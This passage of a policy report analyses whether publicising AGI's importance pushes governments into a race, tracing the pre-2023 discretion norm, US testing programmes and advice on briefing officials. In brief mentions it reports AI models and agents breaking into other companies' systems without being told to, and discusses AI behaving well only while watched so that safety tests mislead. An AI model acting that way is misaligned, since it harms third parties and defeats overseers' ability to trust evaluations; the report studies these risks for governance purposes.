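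The work changed less than the new names suggest. CAISI continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In May 2026 CAISI's parent agency announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though the agency later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive.

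The following month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The order asks companies to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outsider can catch mistakes.

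*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration settled the details of the tests on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Those incidents probably made the order harder to ignore, though they can't explain why Trump had signed it in June. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the rules for the tests were still secret in September.

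That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). British access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

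The interruption was short, but it shows how the two effects of attention can conflict. Warnings in 2023 helped create the British institute. Three years later, American officials took AI's hacking abilities seriously enough to shut the institute out, even though Britain is a close ally.

Britain could do little about this because its institute has no legal right to see a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy. For example, Britain has no power to demand access to models or halt their release, and it doesn't require companies to report incidents. The committee of MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

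The attention of 2023 therefore produced skilled testers but no powers to back them up. This gain was modest in 2025, when few politicians seemed to care, but it was worth more in 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real systems and governments already had people who knew how to study such agents.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* is more critical, arguing that existential risk often drew policymakers away from harms that companies were already causing, and that support for regulation then quickly collapsed. Sam Altman, for example, went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. Hoes and Gilardi found in an experiment that stories about extinction don't make individuals care less about current harms, but legislatures have limited time, so attention to extinction could still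 displace laws on those harms.

### Could a call for a pause start a government project?

Some people who want to stop AI development worry that campaigning for a pause could speed it up. A few people who heard the early warnings decided to build AGI themselves, and some governments could do the same. A government building AGI can do much more harm than a start-up because it can raise money through taxes, take over companies and keep its work secret.

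It also takes fewer governments to start a race than to make a treaty work. Suppose ten governments hear a warning, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to build AGI. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent, but a treaty might work only if nearly all ten hold back. However, few governments could afford to compete with the leading companies. If only two can, the chance that at least one decides to build falls to 19 percent.

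The usual reply is that the race has already begun. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had enough money and talent to build dangerous AI without government help, so keeping officials uninformed protected nobody. Each company is reluctant to stop while its rivals continue, and only governments could make them all stop. On this view, a government that entered the race might even slow it by dividing researchers and chips among more projects.

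That last suggestion is doubtful, because a government could just as easily pool the companies' chips. The rest of the reply is convincing about companies but less so about governments, most of which weren't trying to build AGI in 2023. Even after a race has started, a warning can bring in another competitor, and a treaty might delay AGI by only a few years.

So far, people who urged officials to win an AGI race have a worse record than those who urged a pause. No government is known to have started an AGI project because of a pause campaign, but the US-China commission proposed a crash programme after the publication of *Situational Awareness*, which favoured a government project.

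### Landau-Taylor's charge

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues more broadly that people who fear superintelligence inspired the companies that are building it, by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are now making the same mistake with governments. If they persuade the US government that AI is too important to leave to private companies, he predicts, it will fund military research, as it has for every powerful new technology for a century. The same researchers would then do much the same work for military laboratories.

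Landau-Taylor says he raised the problem in 2013, when a campaign to publicize the risk was starting. He asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), why the campaign would help if it might inspire people to speed up AI research. By his account, both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory of conversations 12 years earlier, but it suggests the leaders had at least considered the hazard.

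He also cites funding and recruitment as evidence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a major donor to effective altruism, invested $500 million in Anthropic, four times what the company had raised in 2021. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of AI companies were welcome to recruit at effective altruism conferences.

This is good evidence that people worried about AI helped to build it, but much of it isn't evidence of an attention hazard. Open Philanthropy knew the arguments about danger very well when it deliberately chose to fund OpenAI, so saying less in public about AGI's power would not have prevented the grant.

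Landau-Taylor also denies that slowing AI down would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could mean AGI arrives under a less competent government. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, readers objected that the time gained by a delay is mainly for technical safety research, which accumulates even while governments decline. They added that most AI policy groups want more transparency from companies, more safety research and similar measures, and don't campaign for a pause.

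Another reader argued that a government that cared about AI could speed up safety research much more than AI development. By this reader's estimate, the world spent about $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on building AI. Adding $10 billion to each would multiply safety spending by about a hundred and raise development spending by only 5 percent. But the safety field couldn't absorb that much money until it had trained many more researchers, and a government that had learned only that AI is powerful would have little reason to spend anything on safety.

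The prediction about Washington looks partly right. Security agencies lead the new American testing programme, and the Pentagon has been buying more AI. But private companies still fund and direct AGI development. Landau-Taylor's history is also too uniform. Since 2015, Congress has effectively blocked attempts to create gene-edited babies, and the armed forces have not taken over the work. But such gene editing has little obvious military use, so a government may be more tempted to take over AGI.

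The essay also claims there is no reason to expect superintelligence soon, which AI's progress since then has made very hard to believe. But the accusation doesn't depend on this claim, and having sped up superintelligence is more serious if it is near.

### When the gain outweighs the harm

Whether a message does more good than harm depends partly on what its audience already believes. The following example, including its numbers, was made up for this report.

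Suppose a message brings a governance gain of *g*, such as a law that requires testing. It also convinces people that AGI is decisive, and they start or join a race. Let *h* be the harm if it newly convinced every decision-maker. If a share *p* of them already sees AGI as decisive, the message can newly convince only the rest, so its net value is:

*g* − (1 − *p*)*h*

With *g* = 1 and *h* = 4, the results are:

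| Already convinced (*p*) | Harm from new racers | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | −2 |
| 50% | 2 | −1 |
| 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The message does net harm when *p* is below 75 percent. In general, the threshold is 1 − *g*/*h*, so if *h* were 10, the threshold would be 90 percent. If *h* were no larger than *g*, the message would do no net harm even if the audience had never heard of AGI. Two people who agree about the dangers of AGI can disagree about publicity because they make different guesses about *p* or *h*.

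However, the hazard may never fall to zero, because attention can also intensify the race among people who are already convinced. An official who thinks AGI is decisive may ask for a bigger budget after hearing that it is closer than expected. The contest model described earlier predicts the same response from rival countries.

Adding a harm *k* for people who are already convinced changes the net value to *g* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *pk*. If *k* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 75 to about 86 percent, and the gain from a fully convinced audience is only 0.5. If *k* is greater than 1, the message does net harm whatever the audience believes. Arguing that the audience already knows is therefore a good defence only if the message gives those people more reason for caution than for haste.

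A public message also reaches several governments at once. Suppose 90 percent of decision-makers in Washington are convinced but only 30 percent in Beijing, and that *g* and *h* are the same in both. In the simple version, without *k*, the message's net value is 0.6 in Washington and -1.8 in Beijing. Chinese distrust of American warnings would probably reduce both *g* and *h* in Beijing.

The share of convinced officials can also fall. Some of Trump's advisers took AGI much less seriously than Biden's had, so an election can restore the hazard of a message that had become fairly safe. In late 2026 the share is probably much higher in Britain and the United States than it was in 2023. Narayan said that Britain was crossing into "the age of super intelligence". But someone can expect superintelligence without thinking that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, so even this remark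 doesn't establish that *p* is above 75 percent.

### How to estimate *p*, *g* and *h*

Private surveys of officials would be the best way to estimate *p*. They should ask whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, since nearly everyone would agree that AI is important. Exercises like RAND's could show how officials would act on that belief. The survey answers should also be weighted by influence, because a president's opinion matters more than those of a hundred advisers.

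To estimate *g*, researchers could check how many of the vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute the companies' own testers would have missed. They could also check whether legislators who cite the warnings create powers that a new government can't quickly cancel. If Britain's response to the committee's ten gaps leaves testing voluntary, even after the incidents of 2026, the gain from publicity is smaller than advocates hope.

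The harm, *h*, is the hardest to measure because a government may keep an AGI project secret, and its officials may never say what persuaded them. Useful evidence would include both a new budget for building AGI and memos or testimony in which the people who approved it cite a particular warning as their reason. Al-Zawahiri's message was evidence of this kind, but such documents rarely become public.

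An experiment could estimate part of both *g* and *h*. Researchers would brief some legislative staff about AGI, leave others unbriefed, and ask everyone whether they support compulsory testing and whether they support a government project to build AGI. The difference between the groups on testing would help estimate *g*, and the difference on the project would help estimate *h*. The briefings would themselves spread the message, so the experiment would be safest with people who were going to be briefed anyway. Organizations that already brief officials could choose at random whom to brief first, then survey everyone before briefing the rest.

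## The early habit of discretion about AGI, and why it ended

Before ChatGPT, many people who worried about AGI thought it unwise to press its importance on governments or the public. This discretion norm was informal and unenforceable. Some people kept quiet because they feared starting a race, while others expected bad laws or didn't want to look like cranks. Only the fear of starting a race concerns the attention hazard.

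### What people wrote at the time

In December 2013, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute wrote *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, which includes a friend's warning that the idea of AI arms races might itself start one. Tomasik had two private conversations about whether to post about the subject on LessWrong, and the general view was that he should. But he thought people should reach a careful consensus before taking the idea to governments.

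Tomasik quoted a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers described discussing superhuman AI at West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets and staff considered whether the government might prevent such AI because of its risks. They concluded that the government wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Even so, Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about arms races wasn't too risky. Superhuman AI was already in popular films, and governments would have to understand the technology before they could verify limits on it. If they started thinking about it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. Tomasik was writing on exactly this subject and had heard only his friend criticize people for discussing arms races too much in public, so the norm can't have been very strong in 2013.

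The foundation Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky warned that drawing attention to the risks could lead to inaccurate press coverage and then to premature regulation. He worried that if the foundation paid people to study the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. He didn't mention the possibility that publicity would make governments race to develop AI.

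That possibility does appear in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published in 2017 by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In it, Brundage warned readers that they could make an arms race more likely by promoting AI as a strategic advantage "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation". He didn't ask them to avoid officials, and he recommended looking for influential jobs in government, including in defence and intelligence.

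Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more cautious that September. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) reported a "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policies too early, because nobody knew which ones would help. He wrote that it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". He thought only three or four recommendations to governments were sound enough to make, including avoiding arms races. He had also heard people argue that drawing wide attention to AI's problems might be bad, but he described this as a tentative argument that nobody held strongly. The post is now marked as one he no longer endorses.

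Similar advice was still circulating in 2021. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career profile from 80,000 Hours, told newcomers to spend their first few years learning and doing research instead of pushing for a specific proposal, because it's easy to make things worse by accident.

The most explicit advice against publicity came on 19 December 2022, almost three weeks after ChatGPT's release. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) recommended not publicizing AGI risk among the general public if AGI was likely to arrive before 2030. Siméon Campos, whose ideas the post presents, made the familiar point that warning people about AI also tells them how powerful it is, and added that defence establishments have often ignored the dangers of powerful technologies. Campos saw less to lose from publicity if AGI was further away, because governments would probably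 discover its power anyway.

Campos estimated a 60 percent chance that avoiding publicity is a better strategy if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later. This was not an estimate of the chance that publicity does harm. He also limited his advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI. He thought that talking about accidents was probably a good strategy once governments were discussing AGI.

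These texts record a milder norm than the one people now remember. Most recommend doing research first, consulting others and not presenting AI only as a source of power. Evidence that people felt they should keep quiet comes largely from their later recollections. Landau-Taylor remembers asking two leaders of the movement about the hazard in 2013. A LessWrong moderator wrote in 2025 that messages of caution had made them less open about their views than they now wished they had been. A strong norm might leave few documents, because people who think a subject is dangerous to publicize have a reason not to publish advice about it, but a weak norm would also leave few.

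The norm of discretion was never universal. Bostrom published a bestseller about superintelligence in 2014, and three organizations concerned about AI wrote to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

### Why people kept quiet

People who feared a race thought that publicity would make governments too enthusiastic about AI. In 2016, Karnofsky feared almost the opposite, that early regulation might slow AI development or drive research underground or abroad. He thought the AI systems of the time did a lot of good and posed few risks. Both fears could be justified, because a regulator and a defence ministry may respond differently to the same warning.

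The reputational worry was that people would stop listening. Karnofsky thought AI researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk, and Brundage warned that sensational claims could discredit the field. This fear may have been exaggerated. Open Philanthropy asked to talk to 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent people it thought might be sceptical declined to talk.

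In December 2022, Grace described a related "quasi-taboo" on proposals to slow AI down. That is a different subject from AGI's strategic importance, but the reasons for avoiding the two subjects overlapped. People told her that slowing down would mean losing an arms race, that regulators didn't understand advanced AI, and that AI developers were friends whose goodwill was useful.

The reasons need separating because different events would weaken them:

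| Reason for discretion | What people feared | What would weaken the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention hazard | Governments start or speed up a race | Governments already see AGI as decisive |
| Poor regulation | Rules slow useful work or push it abroad | AI becomes dangerous enough to need rules, and people know how to write them |
| Reputation | Officials and scientists dismiss the speaker | Respected people give the same warning |

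In 2017, Flynn listed attention hazards and reputation hazards separately among the questions that needed research, so at least some people in the field already distinguished them. In conversation, though, someone could easily cite attention hazards, the nobler reason, to explain a silence that was partly due to embarrassment.

### 2023

ChatGPT weakened the attention-hazard argument for discretion. Governments and investors were now watching companies race to build AI, so staying quiet could no longer keep them from noticing it. One writer on a forum for effective altruists had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, fearing they would invest in it. The reaction to ChatGPT persuaded the writer that talking to governments was among the best options left, and the writer hoped to prepare officials to act quickly if an AI system did something frightening.

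The public statements of 2023 did more to weaken the reputational argument. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), but drew strong criticism from people working on AI policy and exposed a conflict between those most worried about AI's existing harms and those most worried about future ones. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, which made it hard for officials to dismiss the worry as eccentric, even if they thought the signatories were wrong.

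Advocates also began going to legislators directly. In May and June, Akash Wasil of the Center for AI Safety held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, most of them arranged through a mass email. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a discussion with hath, he said that Congress had no settled opinions on AI policy and that many staffers seemed eager to learn. He thought it helped to keep repeating the ideas, since each staffer had about a hundred other priorities. The reply was that people were repeating ideas about those other priorities too, and that many staffers are good at pretending to listen. Staff at the Center for AI Policy met more than 50 congressional staffers and started drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

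Some people were still cautious. Late in 2023, a forum writer worried that if AGI took more than ten years to arrive, the year's extinction warnings would look silly by 2028, and officials who had staked their reputations on them would feel foolish. The writer's concern was credibility, not the risk of starting a race.

### The argument for plain speech

A narrower kind of discretion survived in Washington. Some advocates who feared extinction talked to officials about terrorists using chatbots to make biological weapons, or about job losses, because these sounded more respectable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attacked this habit in 2025, in online material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, make four objections:

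- People are good at noticing when someone is giving arguments that they don't think are the important ones.
- The caution is unnecessary, because officials respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

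They had watched acquaintances raise the smaller dangers for years, and couldn't see that this had achieved anything that would prevent superintelligence.

Soares gives more of the evidence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At one dinner, the boldest thing the other guests would say to an elected official was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked seven national-security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time to read it.

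This is good evidence that a blunt warning no longer ruined a speaker's reputation in Washington. It's less clear how much the book changed anyone's behaviour, since most elected officials declined to comment on it, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't yet do so in public.

An earlier dispute, over the California AI safety bill SB 1047, was harder to settle. Soares had urged the bill's drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. After the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He thought it looked "fishy" for people who feared that everyone would die to ask mainly for annual reports. Each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed. The strong endorsements later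 surprised the drafter, who still pointed out that although courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

Soares's evidence is mostly about whether officials take the warning seriously, while the attention hazard is about how they then respond. His most revealing example of a response is Vice President JD Vance's. Shortly after Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was considering the real problem. Both reactions are reasonable. Vance had understood the danger, but his fear of China's AI still outweighed the reassurance a pause would offer. His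 worry is very close to what Chalmers heard at West Point about fifteen years earlier.

### What discretion cost

The most practical objection to discretion is that other people would describe AGI to governments instead. A reader who claimed an inside view of Washington made this point under Flynn's post in 2017, saying that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had certainly noticed Putin's remark about ruling the world. If people concerned about safety held back, others would set policy with less thought. It would be better for officials to first learn about AI as a safety problem than as a military advantage.

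Events largely support this, since Altman and other technology executives were soon telling officials about a race with China. But speaking up did not guarantee a better message. Even Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety, presented AGI as a prize.

Discretion can also damage trust, especially when it gives a false impression. An expert who never raises AGI with a minister has misled nobody. Tomasik considered going further if talking about AI arms races proved too dangerous. Advocates might then encourage international cooperation "without explaining why", since there were plenty of other grounds for it. A minister who later learned the real reason might wonder what else the advocates had left out. The risk of discovery was high because people discussed the norm of discretion on public websites. Nobody seems to have documented an official who found out and stopped listening, so the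 size of this harm is uncertain.

Finally, a norm can't bind people who disagree with it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else correctly judges that it would do harm. Suppose publicizing AGI is harmful, and 50 writers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it isn't. The chance that at least one publishes is about 92 percent.

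People usually cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason to consult others first, as Tomasik did. It also shows that a norm of discretion can achieve little when a single defector can undo it. In the discussion of his 2022 post, Campos urged a writer not to publish a book about uncontrollable AI before talking to people in industry and government. The writer answered that the book would definitely come out, and that it had probably been too late for secrecy since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Companies raising money for AGI had even less reason to keep quiet.

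### Did it buy time?

The best defence of discretion is that it may have delayed a government race by several years. Campos estimated in late 2022 that the largest training runs cost no more than about $200 million, while even a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI, 250 times as much. A new government laboratory would have struggled to catch up with the leading companies, which Campos said had years of accumulated expertise, but a government could have given those companies the money.

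The delay would also have been useful because in 2017 Flynn could offer governments only a handful of recommendations, and few people were working on better ones. If officials had become alarmed then, they would have found many reasons to build AGI but hardly any detailed plans for controlling it. By 2023, there were at least some researchers to staff the new safety institutes.

However, officials who did hear about AGI early mostly did nothing. Altman's appeal to intelligence officials in 2017 failed, and in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still estimated that general AI was decades away. If direct appeals had so little effect, governments probably wouldn't have acted in the 2010s even if people had discussed AGI more openly. Discretion is more likely to have mattered between 2020, when research on scaling began to persuade people such as Ben Buchanan, and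 the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In that case, discretion delayed government attention by closer to two years than ten.

Even this estimate is weak, because a few isolated appeals can't show how governments would have responded to a long public campaign. Discretion is supposed to have prevented a crash programme, but also an agreement, and there are no records of either because neither happened. Historians also can't compare a period of silence with a period of openness, since many people ignored the norm. The most useful new evidence would be private correspondence in which someone decided not to brief a particular official, along with records of what that official then believed.

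Some people who now favour slowing AI think that the most dangerous stage is when governments understand enough about AGI to want it but not enough to fear it. If so, discretion could only postpone that stage, and governments would reach it with more capable AI and less time to learn why they should fear it. The value of the delay then depends on how well people used it to prepare what they would eventually tell governments.

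## Rules for talking about AGI's importance without feeding a race

Several writers have suggested what to tell governments about AGI without encouraging a race. Their advice rests more on argument than on evidence, because hardly anyone has measured how officials respond to different messages.

### Explain how AGI could harm its builder

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky warns against saying only that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, since many people react by wanting to build it before others do. He also warns against saying that AI is dangerous without explaining much about how. A vague warning makes AI sound powerful and leaves people with a poor idea of what could go wrong, so they may later decide that the danger was smaller than they had thought and support developing AI as fast as possible. For instance, an official who has heard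 only that chatbots might help terrorists could lose interest once companies learn to block those requests.

Karnofsky would rather people explained how an AI system could develop dangerous goals and harm whoever built it, including why it might behave well only while people are watching. He wants them to explain this because films have made the danger familiar but also easy to dismiss as science fiction.

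One of his analogies is the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during his sport's crackdown on drugs but turned out to have hidden his doping very well. Safety tests on an AI system could mislead people in the same way. This analogy explains a danger without making AI sound worth having. A comparison to nuclear weapons also conveys danger, but it makes AI sound worth having because armies want nuclear weapons.

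No experiment seems to have compared this kind of explanation with a vaguer warning. The public statement of May 2023 is some evidence against the advice, because it made worry about extinction more respectable without explaining how AI could cause it. It may have worked because it called for a "global priority" rather than a national one, and because famous scientists signed it, so less famous speakers probably need to explain more.

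### Aim for understanding

Karnofsky also prefers repeated conversations with people who know the speaker over messages that spread widely online, except for the few people who can convey subtle ideas in such messages. The friend in his story could still hear about the danger if he came back the following week.

Karnofsky's standard for success is that listeners can defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, since someone can agree that AI safety is important without understanding why.

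This advice comes from his experience and judgement. It is also weaker in government, where listeners change jobs. Several of Biden's officials had spent years learning about AGI, and the White House lost most of the benefit when they left in January 2025.

Karnofsky faced the same problem with his own series of essays, which argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. He thought readers needed to accept something like this before they could help, so he published it and took several precautions:

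- He put "most important century" in the title, expecting a time frame to excite the people he worried about less than the readers he wanted.
- He raised the danger of AI with unintended goals in two essays before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive.
- He wrote at length about the problems with emphasizing competition over caution.
- He ended the series by arguing against being too eager to act.
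- He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.

The order of the essays seems the most useful precaution. A reader who stopped halfway would still have read about the danger before learning that it might be close. But Karnofsky didn't claim to have got the balance right, and nobody seems to have surveyed his readers about what they did next. Waiting for invitations is also a poor way to reach national-security officials, the audience that worried him most.

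### Say who is racing, and towards what

In a paper that jointly won the best-paper award at a 2018 AI ethics conference, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered how both the rhetoric of an AI race and an actual race could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. They also looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

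The question was still open a year later. In *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed topics for discussion that included how to talk about a race to AGI and what could replace the "arms race" framing. He described AI as many separate competitions with changing leaders, but suggested that a race to AGI might not have room for many winners.

His 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is much blunter. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and that many people who promote the idea of a US-China race benefit from it, for example through their investments or looser regulation.

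A speaker doesn't have to avoid the word "race" altogether. American companies plainly are racing, and hiding that would be misleading. But the word can imply more than the speaker knows. Lawfare shares Anthropic's objection that there is no finish line, since countries can keep accumulating military AI and copying one another's advances. The AI Impacts blog distinguishes between people moving fast and a contest in which moving fast is the best selfish strategy. Only such a contest could justify hurrying at other people's expense, so a speaker who hasn't shown that one exists should say only that companies are moving fast.

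Comparisons to the Manhattan Project need even more evidence, because they suggest a secret, centralized government programme with a single goal. One sign of such a programme would be a government taking control of its country's computing power, but Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do this. Rendall and colleagues write that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI.

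It is hard to show that race language does harm. CSET's *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. These descriptions peaked in 2015 as a share of all articles about AI, and most of them were used to explain events. The Americans who most often used them to call for action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon. So if safety advocates stopped talking about a race, officials would still hear about it from many other people.

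The best evidence of harm is an anecdote reported by Transformer. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Describe the rival's programme accurately

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke gave a good example in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that China was "not presently racing towards AGI" and gave reasons that readers could check: China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, most influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent, and there was no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also granted that rivalry over AI was inevitable for now. The word "presently" matters because the description could go out of date.

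Selective quotation can make an accurate source misleading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that when Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology in April 2025, he also urged officials to master advanced chips and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". An American hawk could quote only the call for chips, and an advocate of cooperation could quote only the warning. Someone writing an honest briefing would include both and acknowledge that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions largely from its public statements.

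Translation can mislead too. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the promise in China's latest five-year plan to explore ways of developing it may sound more dramatic in English.

The advice to describe a rival accurately has better historical support than the other rules, since a false belief about Soviet missiles helped speed up the American build-up. Speakers should follow it even if it has no effect on a race.

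### Suggest something other than building faster

An official who learns that AGI is extremely important will want to know what to do about it. If the speaker has no suggestion, the official may default to trying to build it first, as governments often do with valuable technologies.

There are several alternatives to a race. Karnofsky suggests that developers should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before deploying it. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, and would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to control it. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) recommended talks with China and Russia about AI in nuclear command and control. They expected AI to improve weapons only gradually. That looks doubtful now that models can hack real systems,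 but faster improvement would strengthen the case for talks.

The experiment by Zhang and Dafoe gives this advice some indirect support, since it suggested that people don't see a conflict between arming and cooperating unless somebody explains it. For the same reason, it is better to suggest policies that make racing harder. A rule that developers must pass a safety test before they train a more capable model does this more than funding for safety research, which a government can increase while still racing.

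### Ask test readers what they would do

Advocates could also test a message on people like its intended audience. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in Europe and the United States. Most of the language described AI as a journey, a race, a war or something under construction. Stone concluded that companies choose such language deliberately while advocates don't, and that the public ends up seeing AI the way companies do. This gives advocates a reason to choose their words more carefully, but it doesn't establish which words would work.

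A useful way to test a message would be to ask readers what they think the government should do next. Asking whether they agree with it isn't enough, because the friend in Karnofsky's story would have agreed.

Testing a message on a few readers can miss a rare but dangerous reaction. Suppose 14 percent of officials would respond to a briefing by wanting to build AGI faster. If 20 of them read a draft, there is about a 5 percent chance that none would react that way. A few influential people may be enough to start a government project, so a test with no bad reactions doesn't prove that a message is safe. A test in Washington also doesn't show how readers in Beijing would react, and American warnings can arrive there within days.

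### Rewriting a briefing

Suppose a briefing for American officials contains this sentence:

> AGI will decide who leads the world, and the United States is in a race with China to build it first.

A better version would be:

> AGI could make a country much more powerful, but a country that builds it could also lose control of it. In July 2026, an American company's AI agents attacked another company, although nobody had told them to. China's published plans concentrate on using AI in industry, though some Chinese companies want to build AGI. The United States should make developers pass independent safety tests before they train more capable systems, and negotiate with China about doing the same.

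The changes have different purposes:

- "Will decide who leads the world" becomes "could make a country much more powerful", because experts disagree about whether AGI would be decisive. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, and a China analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute is sceptical that AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The new wording is true even if they are wrong.
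- The danger comes in the same sentence as the power, so an official who stops reading there has still seen both. It falls on the country that builds AGI, which gives that country a reason to be careful with its own project.
- The attack makes loss of control concrete. Because the company was American, officials can't assume that only careless foreigners have this problem.
- The description of China replaces the claim of a race between governments and includes the fact that best supports the hawks, the ambitions of Chinese companies.
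- The recommendation gives officials something to do. They can start testing American systems even if China refuses to negotiate.

Officials who read the new version will still learn that AGI could bring power, so some of the hazard remains. Advocates can leave that clause out if they want only safety tests, but they have to keep it if they want a treaty against building AGI.

### When the rules conflict

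The new version is also nearly four times as long as the original. The advice often makes a message harder to deliver in other ways too:

| Advice | Conflict with candour | Conflict with persuading hawkish officials | Conflict with brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how AGI could harm its builder | Small, if the speaker admits that experts disagree about the risk | They may find it far-fetched | Large, because the mechanism takes time to explain |
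| Prefer repeated contact and real understanding | None, if the speaker is open about the purpose | Small, but officials have to keep agreeing to meet | Large |
| Avoid race and Manhattan Project comparisons | Large, if the speaker believes that governments are racing | Large, because fear of China wins support in Washington | Moderate, because the accurate description is longer |
| Describe rivals accurately | None | Moderate, because the facts may make the threat seem less urgent | Moderate, because accuracy needs qualifications |
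| Suggest something other than building faster | Small, unless the speaker really does favour building faster | Depends on the suggestion | Small |
| Test the message | Moderate, because a speaker may come to prefer what works to what is true | None, since testing can help | None |

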